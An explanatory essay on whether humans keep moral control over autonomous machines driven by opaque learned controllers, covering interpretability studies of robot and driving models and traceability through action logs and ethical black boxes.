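# Autonomous machines that act without a human in the loop: transparency, traceability and moral control

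## The argument and the machines it concerns

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without needing a human decision while it runs. Robot taxis, some household robots and some weapons fit this description or come close. More and more of them use a model trained on examples to choose their next movement, and people often cannot follow how such a model gets from input to output. This is called opacity. Philosophers, engineers and military lawyers disagree about whether anyone keeps moral control over such a machine, meaning that what the machine does depends on a person's moral judgement.

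In *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) argued that opacity becomes more serious when a system's output is an action. They argued that people can then step in only after detecting bad consequences, which in many cases amounts to losing moral control.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine security staff who use an opaque object recogniser, a program that labels the things in a camera image, to flag possible threats. It flags an unarmed person, but a guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and takes no further action. If an arms maker built the same recogniser into a weapon that selects and attacks whatever is labelled a threat, it could make the same mistake, but nobody would look at the footage before the weapon fired.

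Here, saying that a weapon "selects" or a machine "chooses" means only that the program's output determines which movement comes next. The argument needs no stronger sense, and the verbs imply nothing about minds. Wood and Rebera would rather drop them because, in their view, machines only execute processes.

### Learned controllers

The simplest way to make a machine act is to write a list of condition-action rules, such as "if the distance to the obstacle ahead falls below two metres, brake". Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues recount that the first expert systems worked this way. Programmers turned a specialist's knowledge into rules, and they knew why the system did what it did. But rules that covered every past situation could still fail in a new one that nobody had foreseen.

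A learned controller, which engineers call a policy, is a trained model that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Like the list of rules, it is a mathematical function, but it comes from training, and nobody writes down the rule for when to brake. Engineers start with a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and a training program adjusts the weights. In supervised learning, the program compares the network's output with a known right answer for each example and changes the weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which has no right answers to copy, the machine or a simulation of it tries something, a scoring rule returns a reward or a penalty, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever earned more. Somebody still has to set the scoring, for instance how much speed a given gain in safety is worth.

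In January 2026 the robot maker Figure AI presented a humanoid robot that uses a single neural network for balance and whole-body movement. The company trained the network on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and with reinforcement learning in simulation. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, the network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++ code. An outside report, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, says the network has 10 million parameters and makes a thousand corrections a second, and adds that the company published no error rates. A programmer looking for the cause of a stumble could read the 109,504 lines of code, but would learn almost nothing from reading ten million weights one by one. In Figure AI's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robot also opens doors by their lever handles and pushes furniture about, skills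 the company says it added by adding data, without changing the core algorithm.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues see two problems for anyone who has to make a moral decision about such a system. The first is that any system, old or new, is reliable only within the range of situations its makers prepared it for. For a learned system, the training examples alone set that range, and no written rule states its limits. The second problem is opacity, which they consider specific to learned systems. Even with full access to a neural network's internals, they write, people often cannot understand how it arrives at its mapping from inputs to outputs. They think reinforcement learning makes this worse when the machine keeps adjusting its own weights, because even the programmer may then no longer know which input leads to which output.

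Transparency and traceability are better kept separate, although the paper discusses opacity under the heading "Traceability (transparency)", as if the two words meant the same thing. Transparency is the degree to which a given audience can know how a system works and why it produced an output. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through recorded steps to its causes and to the people accountable for it. A robot may keep a flawless log of every sensor reading and command even though nobody can explain why a particular reading led to a particular command.

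### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in these phrases probably comes from control theory, where a control loop is the cycle of sensing and responding that steers a system towards its goal. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) identifies one of the earliest uses in a 1972 US patent for automated aircraft control. The patent describes leaving the controller out of the loop and letting the computer direct the planes.

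The definitions most people now use come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call to ban fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a human has to do with their actions. Some select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Others do both by themselves while an operator oversees them and can override. The rest need no human input at all. The same scheme extends to any machine:

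- A person is **in the loop** if she must approve each action.
- A person is **on the loop** if she watches and can override.
- People are **out of the loop** if no person is involved while the machine runs.

Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

The human is out of the loop only while the machine runs. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that a human programmer still gives an out-of-the-loop weapon its mission beforehand. A person who sends it to find and destroy enemy tanks can hardly predict where and when it will attack, or which tank. Leveringhaus thinks this unpredictability is roughly what distinguishes an autonomous machine from a merely automated one, though he grants that the boundary is fluid. A thermostat also runs without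 a human in the loop, but this causes no concern.

Researchers on driving define the same three phrases differently. For Merat and colleagues, drivers are in the loop when they physically control the car and monitor the situation, on the loop when they only monitor, and out of the loop whenever they stop monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel. The weapons definitions describe how a machine is built to work with people, while the driving definitions describe a person's state at a given moment, so a car built for a driver on the loop may well carry one who is out of it. The weapons definitions suit the Madrid argument better because it is about how machines are built.

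### Three classes of system

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues classify systems by who makes the final decision. They define action broadly to include a robot's movements, a trade in an electronic market, and the assignment of a right by an institution. The effects of physical actions are the hardest to reverse, and each class includes a physical example.

A *decision-support system* gives information or advice and leaves the final decision to a person. Examples are the guard's recogniser and the "vision AI" that the Australian Army Research Centre describes, which labels items on a soldier's screen as "building", "vehicle" or "person". The user can ignore the label, look for other information or decide that the label answers the wrong question, but may do none of this. The paper lists four things that tempt people to go along with the machine: its output simplifies the problem, following it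 saves time, following it is easier to justify to a superior than departing from it, and it carries the authority of the institution that adopted it. The paper still treats this class as the least problematic, because if any moral judgement is missing, a person gave it up.

A *semi-autonomous system* usually makes its own decisions but hands control to a person in some situations. Either the machine or the person may detect when a handover is needed. The standard example is a car that drives itself and alerts its driver when it reaches its limits. Merat and colleagues note that in some of these designs the driver need not supervise at all between alerts. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues argue that the moral difficulty specific to this class lies in the handover, which can go wrong in both directions. A person may not be ready to take control, and a person who gives it back may leave the machine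 in conditions it cannot handle. The designers must also decide what happens when nobody responds to an alert, since the machine can either get stuck or continue as a fully autonomous system.

The paper defines an *autonomous system* as one that makes all the decisions in all circumstances. Figure AI's robot meets this definition while it unloads a dishwasher with nobody steering it. Very few machines would meet it over their whole lives, since somebody usually switches them on and gives them a job. The definition works better for single functions, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends stating which functions of a system are autonomous and within what limits.

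"Semi-autonomous" means different things in different fields. The January 2023 version of the US military's directive on autonomy in weapons uses the word for weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates this category with "human in the loop" and includes some "fire and forget" missiles in it. Such a missile need not return control to a human after launch, so it is not semi-autonomous in the Madrid sense. The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

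### The argument in six steps

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues never set their argument out as a numbered proof. Its parts lie in two passages some pages apart, one on how learned systems work and one on autonomous systems. In order, and with the gaps filled, it runs like this:

1. People often cannot follow how a learned controller reaches its output.
2. Judging morally whether to let a machine act requires knowing how it will behave.
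3. When the output is an action, no person stands between the machine's choice and its effect.
4. A person can therefore take over or unplug the machine only once somebody has detected bad consequences.
5. Control of that kind is not moral control.
6. Tasks that could end in catastrophe should therefore not go to fully autonomous systems.

The steps are ordered by when a person's moral judgement could bear on an action, which is before the machine starts, while it acts, or afterwards. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to rule out judging in advance, because the person does not know what she would be approving. Under step 3, she has no part in the action as it happens. Step 4 leaves her able to judge only afterwards, which according to step 5 is too late to count.

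Four of the six steps are in the paper. Steps 1 and 2 come from the passage on learned systems, where the second is more demanding than in the list because a moral decision requires knowing how the system will operate "on every alternative under consideration". Step 4 appears almost word for word in the passage on autonomous systems, as does step 6, in two versions. The paper first describes "a justified suspicion" of full autonomy where the consequences may be catastrophic, then states that people can trust an autonomous system with a function only if they expect no fatal consequences. These thresholds differ, since a single death on the road is fatal but few people would call it a catastrophe. The paper gives step 6 as one reason among others for the general preference for semi-autonomous systems.

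Step 3 is only implied. The paper asserts that opacity becomes more serious once the output is an action, but does not explain why. The natural reason is that no person is left to reject the output, since the paper stresses that the user of a decision-support system is free to disregard it.

Step 5 is an addition to the paper's argument. The text goes straight from leaving the operator out of the loop to losing moral control, and then makes the remark about unplugging the machine. Without something like step 5, a reader could accept everything up to step 4 and reply that a person who can unplug the machine has all the moral control she needs. Step 6 also requires a value judgement that the paper does not state: tasks that could end in catastrophe ought to stay under moral control.

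The argument also has an exception. If the programmers had considered every possible set of information and every internal configuration of the machine, they would have made all the moral decisions beforehand, and the machine would merely carry them out. This is easy enough to picture for a lift, but hard to picture for a robot that works from camera images in people's kitchens.

The paper is not entirely clear about how strong its conclusion is. The passage on autonomous systems says that leaving the operator out of the loop means losing moral control "in many cases". The closing section drops that qualification and says that "Moral agency is only possible when there is a 'human-in-the-loop'". Moral agency here is roughly the capacity to choose an action and answer for it, which the paper attributes only to people. "Human-in-the-loop" covers semi-autonomous systems as well as decision support,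 so a driver who reads a novel until the car alerts her to take over would count as in the loop, though she approves hardly any of the car's movements. The six steps can support only the qualified version, because they rely on a premise about what people *often* cannot follow, which does not justify a conclusion about every autonomous machine.

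## Transparency: what can be known about how a learned controller chooses a movement

Step 1 of the argument concerns how a learned controller reaches its output, and step 2 concerns how the machine will behave. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing the other. A driver can know what her brakes will do without understanding hydraulics, and a physicist who knows every part of a double pendulum still cannot predict where it will be in a few minutes. Not knowing how a controller reaches its output therefore threatens moral judgement only if people have no other way to find out what the machine will do.

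### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), an article about programs for tasks such as spam filtering and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep a program's workings secret, or the people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand them. Opacity may also come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, because the program optimises over a huge number of variables at once and people do not reason that way.

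Opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill can be remedied without new science. A regulator can demand the code, an owner can hire someone who reads code, and a robot maker that publishes no error rates can publish them. Step 1 rests on the opacity of scale, which remains even when a qualified person has full access.

Wood and Rebera, who build on Burrell, also separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it but cannot trace all its connections, or when its developers retrain it every few weeks, so each review is out of date before anyone finishes it. It is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, for instance because its layers have no identifiable meaning, or because it rewrites its own program while running, so nobody can establish afterwards which version ran. Wood and Rebera think that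 virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways.

The claim that a learned controller's choices cannot be explained even in principle seems too strong. A machine that rewrites its program could store a copy of every version. And "no meaning that people can identify" may only mean that nobody has identified it yet, since researchers have begun to find some meaning inside these networks. But the argument only needs the choices to be unexplainable in practice, because a hospital manager who must decide this year whether to let a robot onto a ward can't use an explanation that only an ideal reader with unlimited time could find.

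Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system: knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn input into output; knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm; and knowledge of a single run, with the actual hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm and the code would not reveal this.

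Someone who has a neural network's weights and input can, at least for smaller networks, trace every unit's response and so predict the output. But this trace does not explain why the network classified a picture correctly or how much each unit contributed. Engineers who know the training algorithm still cannot state the algorithm the network learned.

Even a step-by-step trace is possible mostly in theory. Creel points out that checking a long program this way could take more than a human lifetime. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines several robot models, including π0.5, which has three billion weights. A person doing one multiplication per second, one for each weight, would need about 95 years to work out a single pass through the model.

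### Transparent to whom

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers treat opacity as a property of the system and others as a description of what people can know. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, takes the second approach, defining a system as transparent to someone to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first while leaving other causes alone changes the second or its probability.

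This definition doesn't require reading the weights. In Vaassen's example, people can understand that the sound gets louder as they turn a volume switch, even if they know nothing about the circuit. Similarly, a person who knows which changes in a scene would make a robot arm move differently partly understands why it moved as it did. Under this definition, researchers can also test step 1 by changing one thing at a time and watching the movement.

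Engineers have tried to write a standard that accounts for how transparency depends on the audience. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, has the same groups, with five levels for each, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

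For the users of a robot, the draft's levels are these:

- Level 1 requires a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
- Level 2 turns the manual into an interactive simulation.
- Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- Level 4 requires a function that answers "what would you do if … ?"

The draft does not define level 5 for users. In 2021 its drafters considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Level 4 comes closest to what step 2 requires, because it concerns movements the robot has not yet made. For example, an old person living with a care robot might ask what it would do if she fell.

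Certifiers first need documents showing how the maker tested the robot. At higher levels, they also need the source code and, for learning systems, the composition and origin of the training data. Investigators need a recording of what happened and, at higher levels, the logged reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. A robot can therefore score well for investigators and badly for users. The minimum for compliance is level 1 for a single group, so a robot with an adequate manual complies. Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only "system x is compliant" would be misleading.

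The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior". A "why" button on a robot with a learned controller could easily give fluent answers that fail this test. The drafters knew neural networks were a problem, and asked whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. They also cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so a fluent but wrong answer would be worse than no answer.

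### One camera picture on its way to the motors

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. In π0.5, this works roughly as follows. The user types an instruction to put the soup in the basket, and the camera supplies a picture as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. The model cuts this grid into small square patches and converts each patch into a long list of numbers, then does the same with the words of the instruction. Its vision-language part recombines these lists layer after layer, until each depends on many others.

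A second part, the action expert, has 18 layers of its own, each of which draws on the vision-language part. It starts with random numbers in 50 slots, one for each of the next 50 steps of the movement, and turns them into 50 commands over several rounds, a technique called flow matching. Ordinary control electronics then convert each command into motor currents.

A person can read the picture, the instruction and the commands, but the lists of numbers that represent patches of the picture are harder to interpret. Image networks of this type use some of their least informative patches to store information about the whole scene, so the numbers for a patch of bare tabletop may describe more than the tabletop. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), a study of attribution methods for robot models, traces some of its results to this known behaviour. A number's position in the grid is therefore not a reliable guide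 to what it represents.

The controller's internal features are even harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues switched off features one at a time in five vision-language-action models. Depending on the model and layer, this had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. This fits with a concept such as "basket" being spread redundantly over several features, so that nobody can point to one number that represents it. The random starting numbers are a smaller complication, because they can make the same picture lead to slightly different movements.

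### What reinforcement learning adds

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues accept that people at least know an ordinary trained network's map from inputs to outputs over the range of the training examples, and that "it extends to anything in between". They think people can lack even this knowledge when a network is trained by reinforcement learning.

A controller trained by reward is hard to check for two reasons. The first is that engineers have no list of correct outputs to check the network against. The situations it met in training depended on the movements the machine happened to try, and many different mappings from situations to movements could have earned the same total reward. The second reason applies only if the weights keep changing in service, because earlier tests then describe a mapping the machine no longer uses.

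This last case is the serious one. If the developers freeze the weights before delivery, anyone with access to the controller can find its output for a particular input by running that input, however the controller was trained. But nobody can check every possible input, because even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and these have too many possible combinations to test.

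Supervised networks have this problem too, and "anything in between" is less safe than it sounds. Grant and colleagues describe a model that learned from demonstrations to put a tin of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm dropped the soup on the floor. So the two kinds of training differ less than Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues suggest, as long as the weights stay fixed.

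### Maps of what mattered in the picture

An attribution map colours the camera picture according to how strongly each part influenced the movement. The usual way to make one is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the command would change if a pixel changed very slightly. *GRAF-VLA* contains such maps for a simulated arm that turns on a faucet. At the start, the influence was weak and confined to the area near the faucet. By the fifteenth step, it was strong on the gripper and the faucet handle, about where a person would look.

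A map of the image regions a controller relies on can look sensible by accident, so researchers check it by altering the image. *See like a Robot* (2026) did this with a controller that receives pointmaps, images in which every pixel carries its position in space. In eight pick-and-place tasks, the researchers masked the region showing the target object and the robot. For comparison, they moved the same mask to an irrelevant place or masked an equal number of scattered pixels. The robot succeeded in 51.5% of attempts with the displaced mask and 52.5% with the scattered one, but did worse when the mask covered the object and the robot, which shows that the controller used that region.

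*GRAF-VLA* ran a similar check on 50 simulated tasks, altering the patches its maps ranked highest and measuring how far the command shifted. Its ranking lost the advantage over other methods when nearly every patch was altered, as expected, because the order then hardly matters.

Other maps are less reassuring. *STAR* (2026), which proposes a way to make robot models rely more on the relevant object, found that without this correction the object often had little influence, and that influence was scattered over the robot and the background. Somebody deciding whether to use such a robot in a new room would want to know that background features such as wallpaper may affect its movements.

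Even a good map shows only which part of the picture influenced the controller, not how the controller used it. If the basket lights up, the controller may be steering towards the basket, or it may be using the basket to recognise a familiar scene and then moving to wherever the basket stood during training. Both would produce the same map, but they would lead to very different behaviour if somebody moved the basket.

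### Reading and changing the inside

To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the network. The least invasive tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. Grant and colleagues trained probes to tell which type of instruction a model had received, such as correct, empty or negated. In the late layers of every model they tested that takes instructions, the probes were right over 99% of the time.

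When instructed *not* to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% in the baseline runs. The network contained information about the instruction, but that information made almost no difference to the movement. This is a general weakness of probes, which detect information present in a network but don't show whether the movement depends on it.

The same team therefore tried a cruder intervention. They recorded the internal numbers in two late layers of the action expert while π0.5 carried out task A. Then they gave the model scene B and the instruction for task B, and overwrote the numbers in those layers with the recorded ones at every moment. If the numbers represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have reached for the cup in the new scene. If they represented positions in space, it should have repeated its old path. The arm followed the old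 path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Two other models did so much less consistently, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, so the result does not hold for all such controllers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so in 49 trials without the recorded numbers, and did so once in 48 trials with random numbers of the same overall size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air.

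Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. This experiment alone may not fully support that conclusion. A movement consists of positions, so one would expect almost any controller to have positions in the last layers before its output. Without the overwriting, the same arm also went to the displaced object. The experiment shows by what point the network has chosen a target, but provides less evidence about how it chooses.

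Researchers can also turn a single feature up or down instead of replacing everything. Häon, Stocking and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), were the first to present a general method, which they tested on one model in simulation and another on a physical arm. They could change the arm's speed and the height of its lift by fixing the values of certain internal units, without retraining. Buurmeijer and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), chose in advance which features to read and control, so they could check their results against a known quantity. Researchers who let a program discover features must decide afterwards what each one means, and can see a pattern that isn't there.

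Steering of this kind meets Vaassen's definition for one property of the movement. Like the listener who knows what the volume switch does, an engineer who knows that raising a certain value makes the arm faster knows a cause of its speed, but she still does not know where the arm will go.

Another result from Grant and colleagues shows how far researchers are from a full reading of the controller's internal numbers. They trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express these numbers as a few active features, ideally ones that people can name. They found 79 concepts related to handling objects. In one version, they averaged the numbers over the 50 slots of the movement. The simplified description captured over 95% of the variation in the averaged numbers, which is excellent by the usual statistical measure, but when they ran π0.5 on it, average success fell from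 89.9% to 3.3%. This was probably because averaging erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

### Reasoning written before the movement

Some driving models write a sentence about the situation before they produce a path, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." If the sentence controlled the path, a person or a second program could read the reason before the car moved, and step 1 would fail for these cars.

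*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some systems produce their written reasoning and the path side by side from the same image features, without making the path depend on the text. They do this because writing out long reasoning takes too much time in traffic. In other designs the text is used to produce the path, and only a test can establish how much its content affects the path.

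The test is to alter the text and see whether the movement changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four models. The researchers let a model write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, fed it back and had the model compute a new path from the same camera pictures and random starting numbers. Some edits reversed or negated the decision, or replaced it with one from another scene. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

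Any change of wording can nudge the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

*effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path)*

*D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

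Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text. Reversing its stated decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the text had about 19% of the effect of the pictures. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, were affected more by whether there was proper text than by what it said. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an average effect of 15.65% on the same scale, against 3.26% for edits that changed the meaning. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of reversing ORION's decision from that of a paraphrase.

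Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak. They compare it with the effect of blanking the car's cameras, an extreme case that makes the link look weaker than it might to a passenger. Reversing the decision in the reasoning shifted the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, easily enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

They also compared the unaltered text with what the car then did. In scenes where the reasoning included a planned move to the left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the measure uses only the end of the path, and a car that nudges left while the road bends right still ends up on the right.

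In the two experiments, AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, but changing the text's meaning hardly changes the path, presumably because both come from the same interpretation of the scene. Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence the path, but its "left" or "right" is almost useless for predicting the direction. A passenger who wants to know what the car is about to do would therefore learn more from AutoVLA's text, while an engineer who hopes to correct the driving by correcting the reasoning would have more success with Alpamayo-1.5.

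The only difference between Alpamayo-1.5 and the earlier Alpamayo-R1 is that Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after its supervised training. It responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but both versions were about equally bad at moving in the announced direction. In this pair, at least, reinforcement learning did not weaken the connection between text and movement.

In a final experiment, the team digitally removed the object described as important in the reasoning from the camera pictures. The new reasoning consistently omitted the object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always change accordingly. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while the path stayed about the same.

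### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

People may not need an explanation of how a robot chose a movement. Alex London argued in 2019, as Vaassen summarises him, that patients, doctors and researchers often do not fully understand how common medical treatments work, and that doctors prescribe them because they have been shown to work. Scott Robbins argued in the same year that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and what is at stake, not on what kind of thing makes it. On this view, a robot with a good enough record could be allowed to act without explanation, at least for many tasks.

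The objection challenges the inference from step 1 to step 2. It grants that nobody can follow how the controller reaches its output but denies that this leaves people ignorant of how the machine will behave. People similarly rely on judges and committees without knowing what happens in their brains. Vaassen, who defends transparency, concedes that an opaque algorithm could in principle do its job perfectly.

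He has a separate reason for wanting explanations, which would apply even if the system performed perfectly. People who do not know what a decision depends on cannot act to change it. His examples are job applications and insurance premiums, but a cyclist who does not know what makes a robot taxi give way is in a similar position.

A machine's track record is a reliable guide only in conditions like those that produced it. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, π0.5 succeeded in 86 to 93% of attempts, and an improved version of another model, OpenVLA, reached 97%. Grant and colleagues report that when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects slightly, the original OpenVLA failed at every task, as did π0, the predecessor of π0.5. π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. Nobody could have predicted these results from the benchmark scores. A track record also applies to only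 one set of weights, so a company that retrains its robot every month has to establish a new record each time.

A defender of London can answer that the tests were too narrow, and that engineers should move the basket in every direction, change the lighting and the furniture, and then approve the robot only for the conditions they have tested. This is sensible, and drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine only for certain patients. But engineers cannot test everything, and to decide which differences are worth testing they need some idea of what the controller responds to. For example, a controller that has learned positions faces a new scene when the basket is five centimetres further left, even though a person would consider it the same scene.

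Partial explanations help with this. An engineer who has seen the experiments on π0.5 knows to test different object positions before different wallpaper, and one who has seen the maps in *STAR* knows to test the wallpaper too. Neither finding gives her what Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues ask for, knowledge of how the system will operate on every alternative. She may still learn enough to approve a robot arm that does one job behind a fence, with the same lighting and the same parts every day. To approve a robot that tidies other people's bedrooms, she would have to know in advance which of the many differences between bedrooms affect its behavior, which nobody currently knows.

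## Traceability: following an action back to its causes and to people

An engineer may be unable to predict which differences between two bedrooms will change what a robot does. If the robot then hurts somebody, she can still try to find out what happened. How far she gets depends on three separate links:

- from the action to the inputs and the version of the model that produced it,
- from the harm to the sequence of events that led to it,
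- from the harm to the people who answer for it.

Suppose a warehouse robot runs into a worker. To trace the action to its inputs, engineers need the camera images, the map and the model weights that produced the robot's last command. The sequence of events also includes things outside the robot, such as a pallet that blocked its view. To trace the action to people, somebody has to find out who left the pallet there, who set the robot's top speed and who approved the robot for that aisle, and then judge whether any of them was at fault. The robot's log can supply nearly everything about the inputs and some of the events, but very little about the people.

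*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, quotes two official definitions of traceability that emphasise different links. An international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, defines it as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A design principle from the US standards institute NIST goes further and requires a trail from a security-relevant action to whoever the system was acting for. The paper accepts both definitions but points out that a record cannot settle whether an action was justified. For example, a log may prove that a manager approved the robot for that aisle, but she may still have been wrong to approve it.

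The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues more broadly in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. A recorder inside the robot cannot meet this requirement alone, because it starts only when somebody switches the robot on, perhaps two years after the designers decided how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety. Investigators also need the design documents, the test reports and the history of the training data, and must know which of these belong to the version that was running.

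In slides on the website of the Italian research foundation FUB (2020), Kroll describes accountability as a relationship in which one party answers to another. A company whose records are perfect but closed to outsiders is therefore not yet accountable to the people its robots injure.

Traceability doesn't require transparency. If the maker of a robot arm that runs on the model π0.5 stores the weights and every input and command, engineers can rerun any movement and still not know why the gripper closed on empty air.

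An old automatic gate is the opposite case. It has a motor, a timer and a pressure switch, and an electrician can read the wiring diagram in five minutes. But if the gate closes on a child's arm and has no log, the electrician can only list possible causes. The switch may have stuck, or somebody may have bypassed it that morning and reconnected it after the accident.

### One log entry and its replay

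*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, who runs a company in this field, proposes a standard record for each action that a learned controller puts forward. The record contains the observations, the system's estimate of its surroundings, the proposed action, the limits in force, the evidence about whether the estimate is reliable, the decision to allow or stop the action, and any fallback. In one example, a robot in a warehouse aisle is told to move to a pallet. The entry below takes the robot's speed and stopping distance from that example. The other details, including the 2.0 metres of free space, are invented.

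| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Camera and laser readings at 14:03:07; a stack of boxes hides part of the aisle |
| State estimate | Speed 1.2 metres per second; 2.0 metres free ahead, according to a map last updated 40 seconds earlier |
| Proposed action | Continue down the aisle at 1.2 metres per second |
| Limit in force | The free distance must be greater than the stopping distance, 0.95 metres |
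| Check result | Passed, action allowed |
| Software version | Identifiers for the controller's weights, the checking program and the map; random starting numbers |

The stopping distance comes from a short calculation:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin*

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres of free space. The check passed because the map showed 2.0 metres. But somebody had put down a crate 0.8 metres ahead since the map's last update, and the robot drove into it.

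An engineer investigating the collision first replays the entry unchanged. She loads the stored versions, feeds in the stored readings and checks whether they produce the same command. If they don't, the record is incomplete, perhaps because nobody stored the random starting numbers.

Then she changes only the free space, from 2.0 metres to 0.8. The check fails and the robot brakes, which is good evidence that the wrong distance caused the check to pass. She can also replay the entry with last month's weights. If the older controller proposes the same speed, the update did not cause the proposal.

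The replay doesn't show that the robot would have missed the crate. Without the margin, it needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it would have stopped five centimetres short if the brakes worked exactly as in the formula. A dusty floor or a heavy load could easily use up those five centimetres. The rest of the recording can't settle this either, because once the robot brakes, its cameras would record different images from those in the log, and people nearby may move differently too. To work out what would have happened after that point, the engineer needs a simulator, and her answer depends on how accurate it is.

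She still doesn't know how the controller arrived at 1.2 metres per second. She can change more inputs to find out which ones affected this command, and under Vaassen's definition that makes the choice partly transparent to her. But the result applies to one moment in one aisle, and the controller may respond to other things a few metres further on. The people who configured the robot are the ones to ask whether it should have been driving on a 40-second-old map.

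### Black boxes for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states. They considered it essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and doubted that the public would trust robots without one.

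*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a draft standard five years later. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect how the robot behaves. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records. The records have fields for sensor values, motor commands, the actual positions of the joints, camera images, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

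Nearly all of these fields are optional. Every record of the robot's operation must have a time and a checksum, a number that reveals accidental changes to the data, but it need not include any sensor readings or decisions. The box must also hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the robot's version number is optional. A robot could therefore meet the draft standard and still leave investigators unable to tell which software it had been running.

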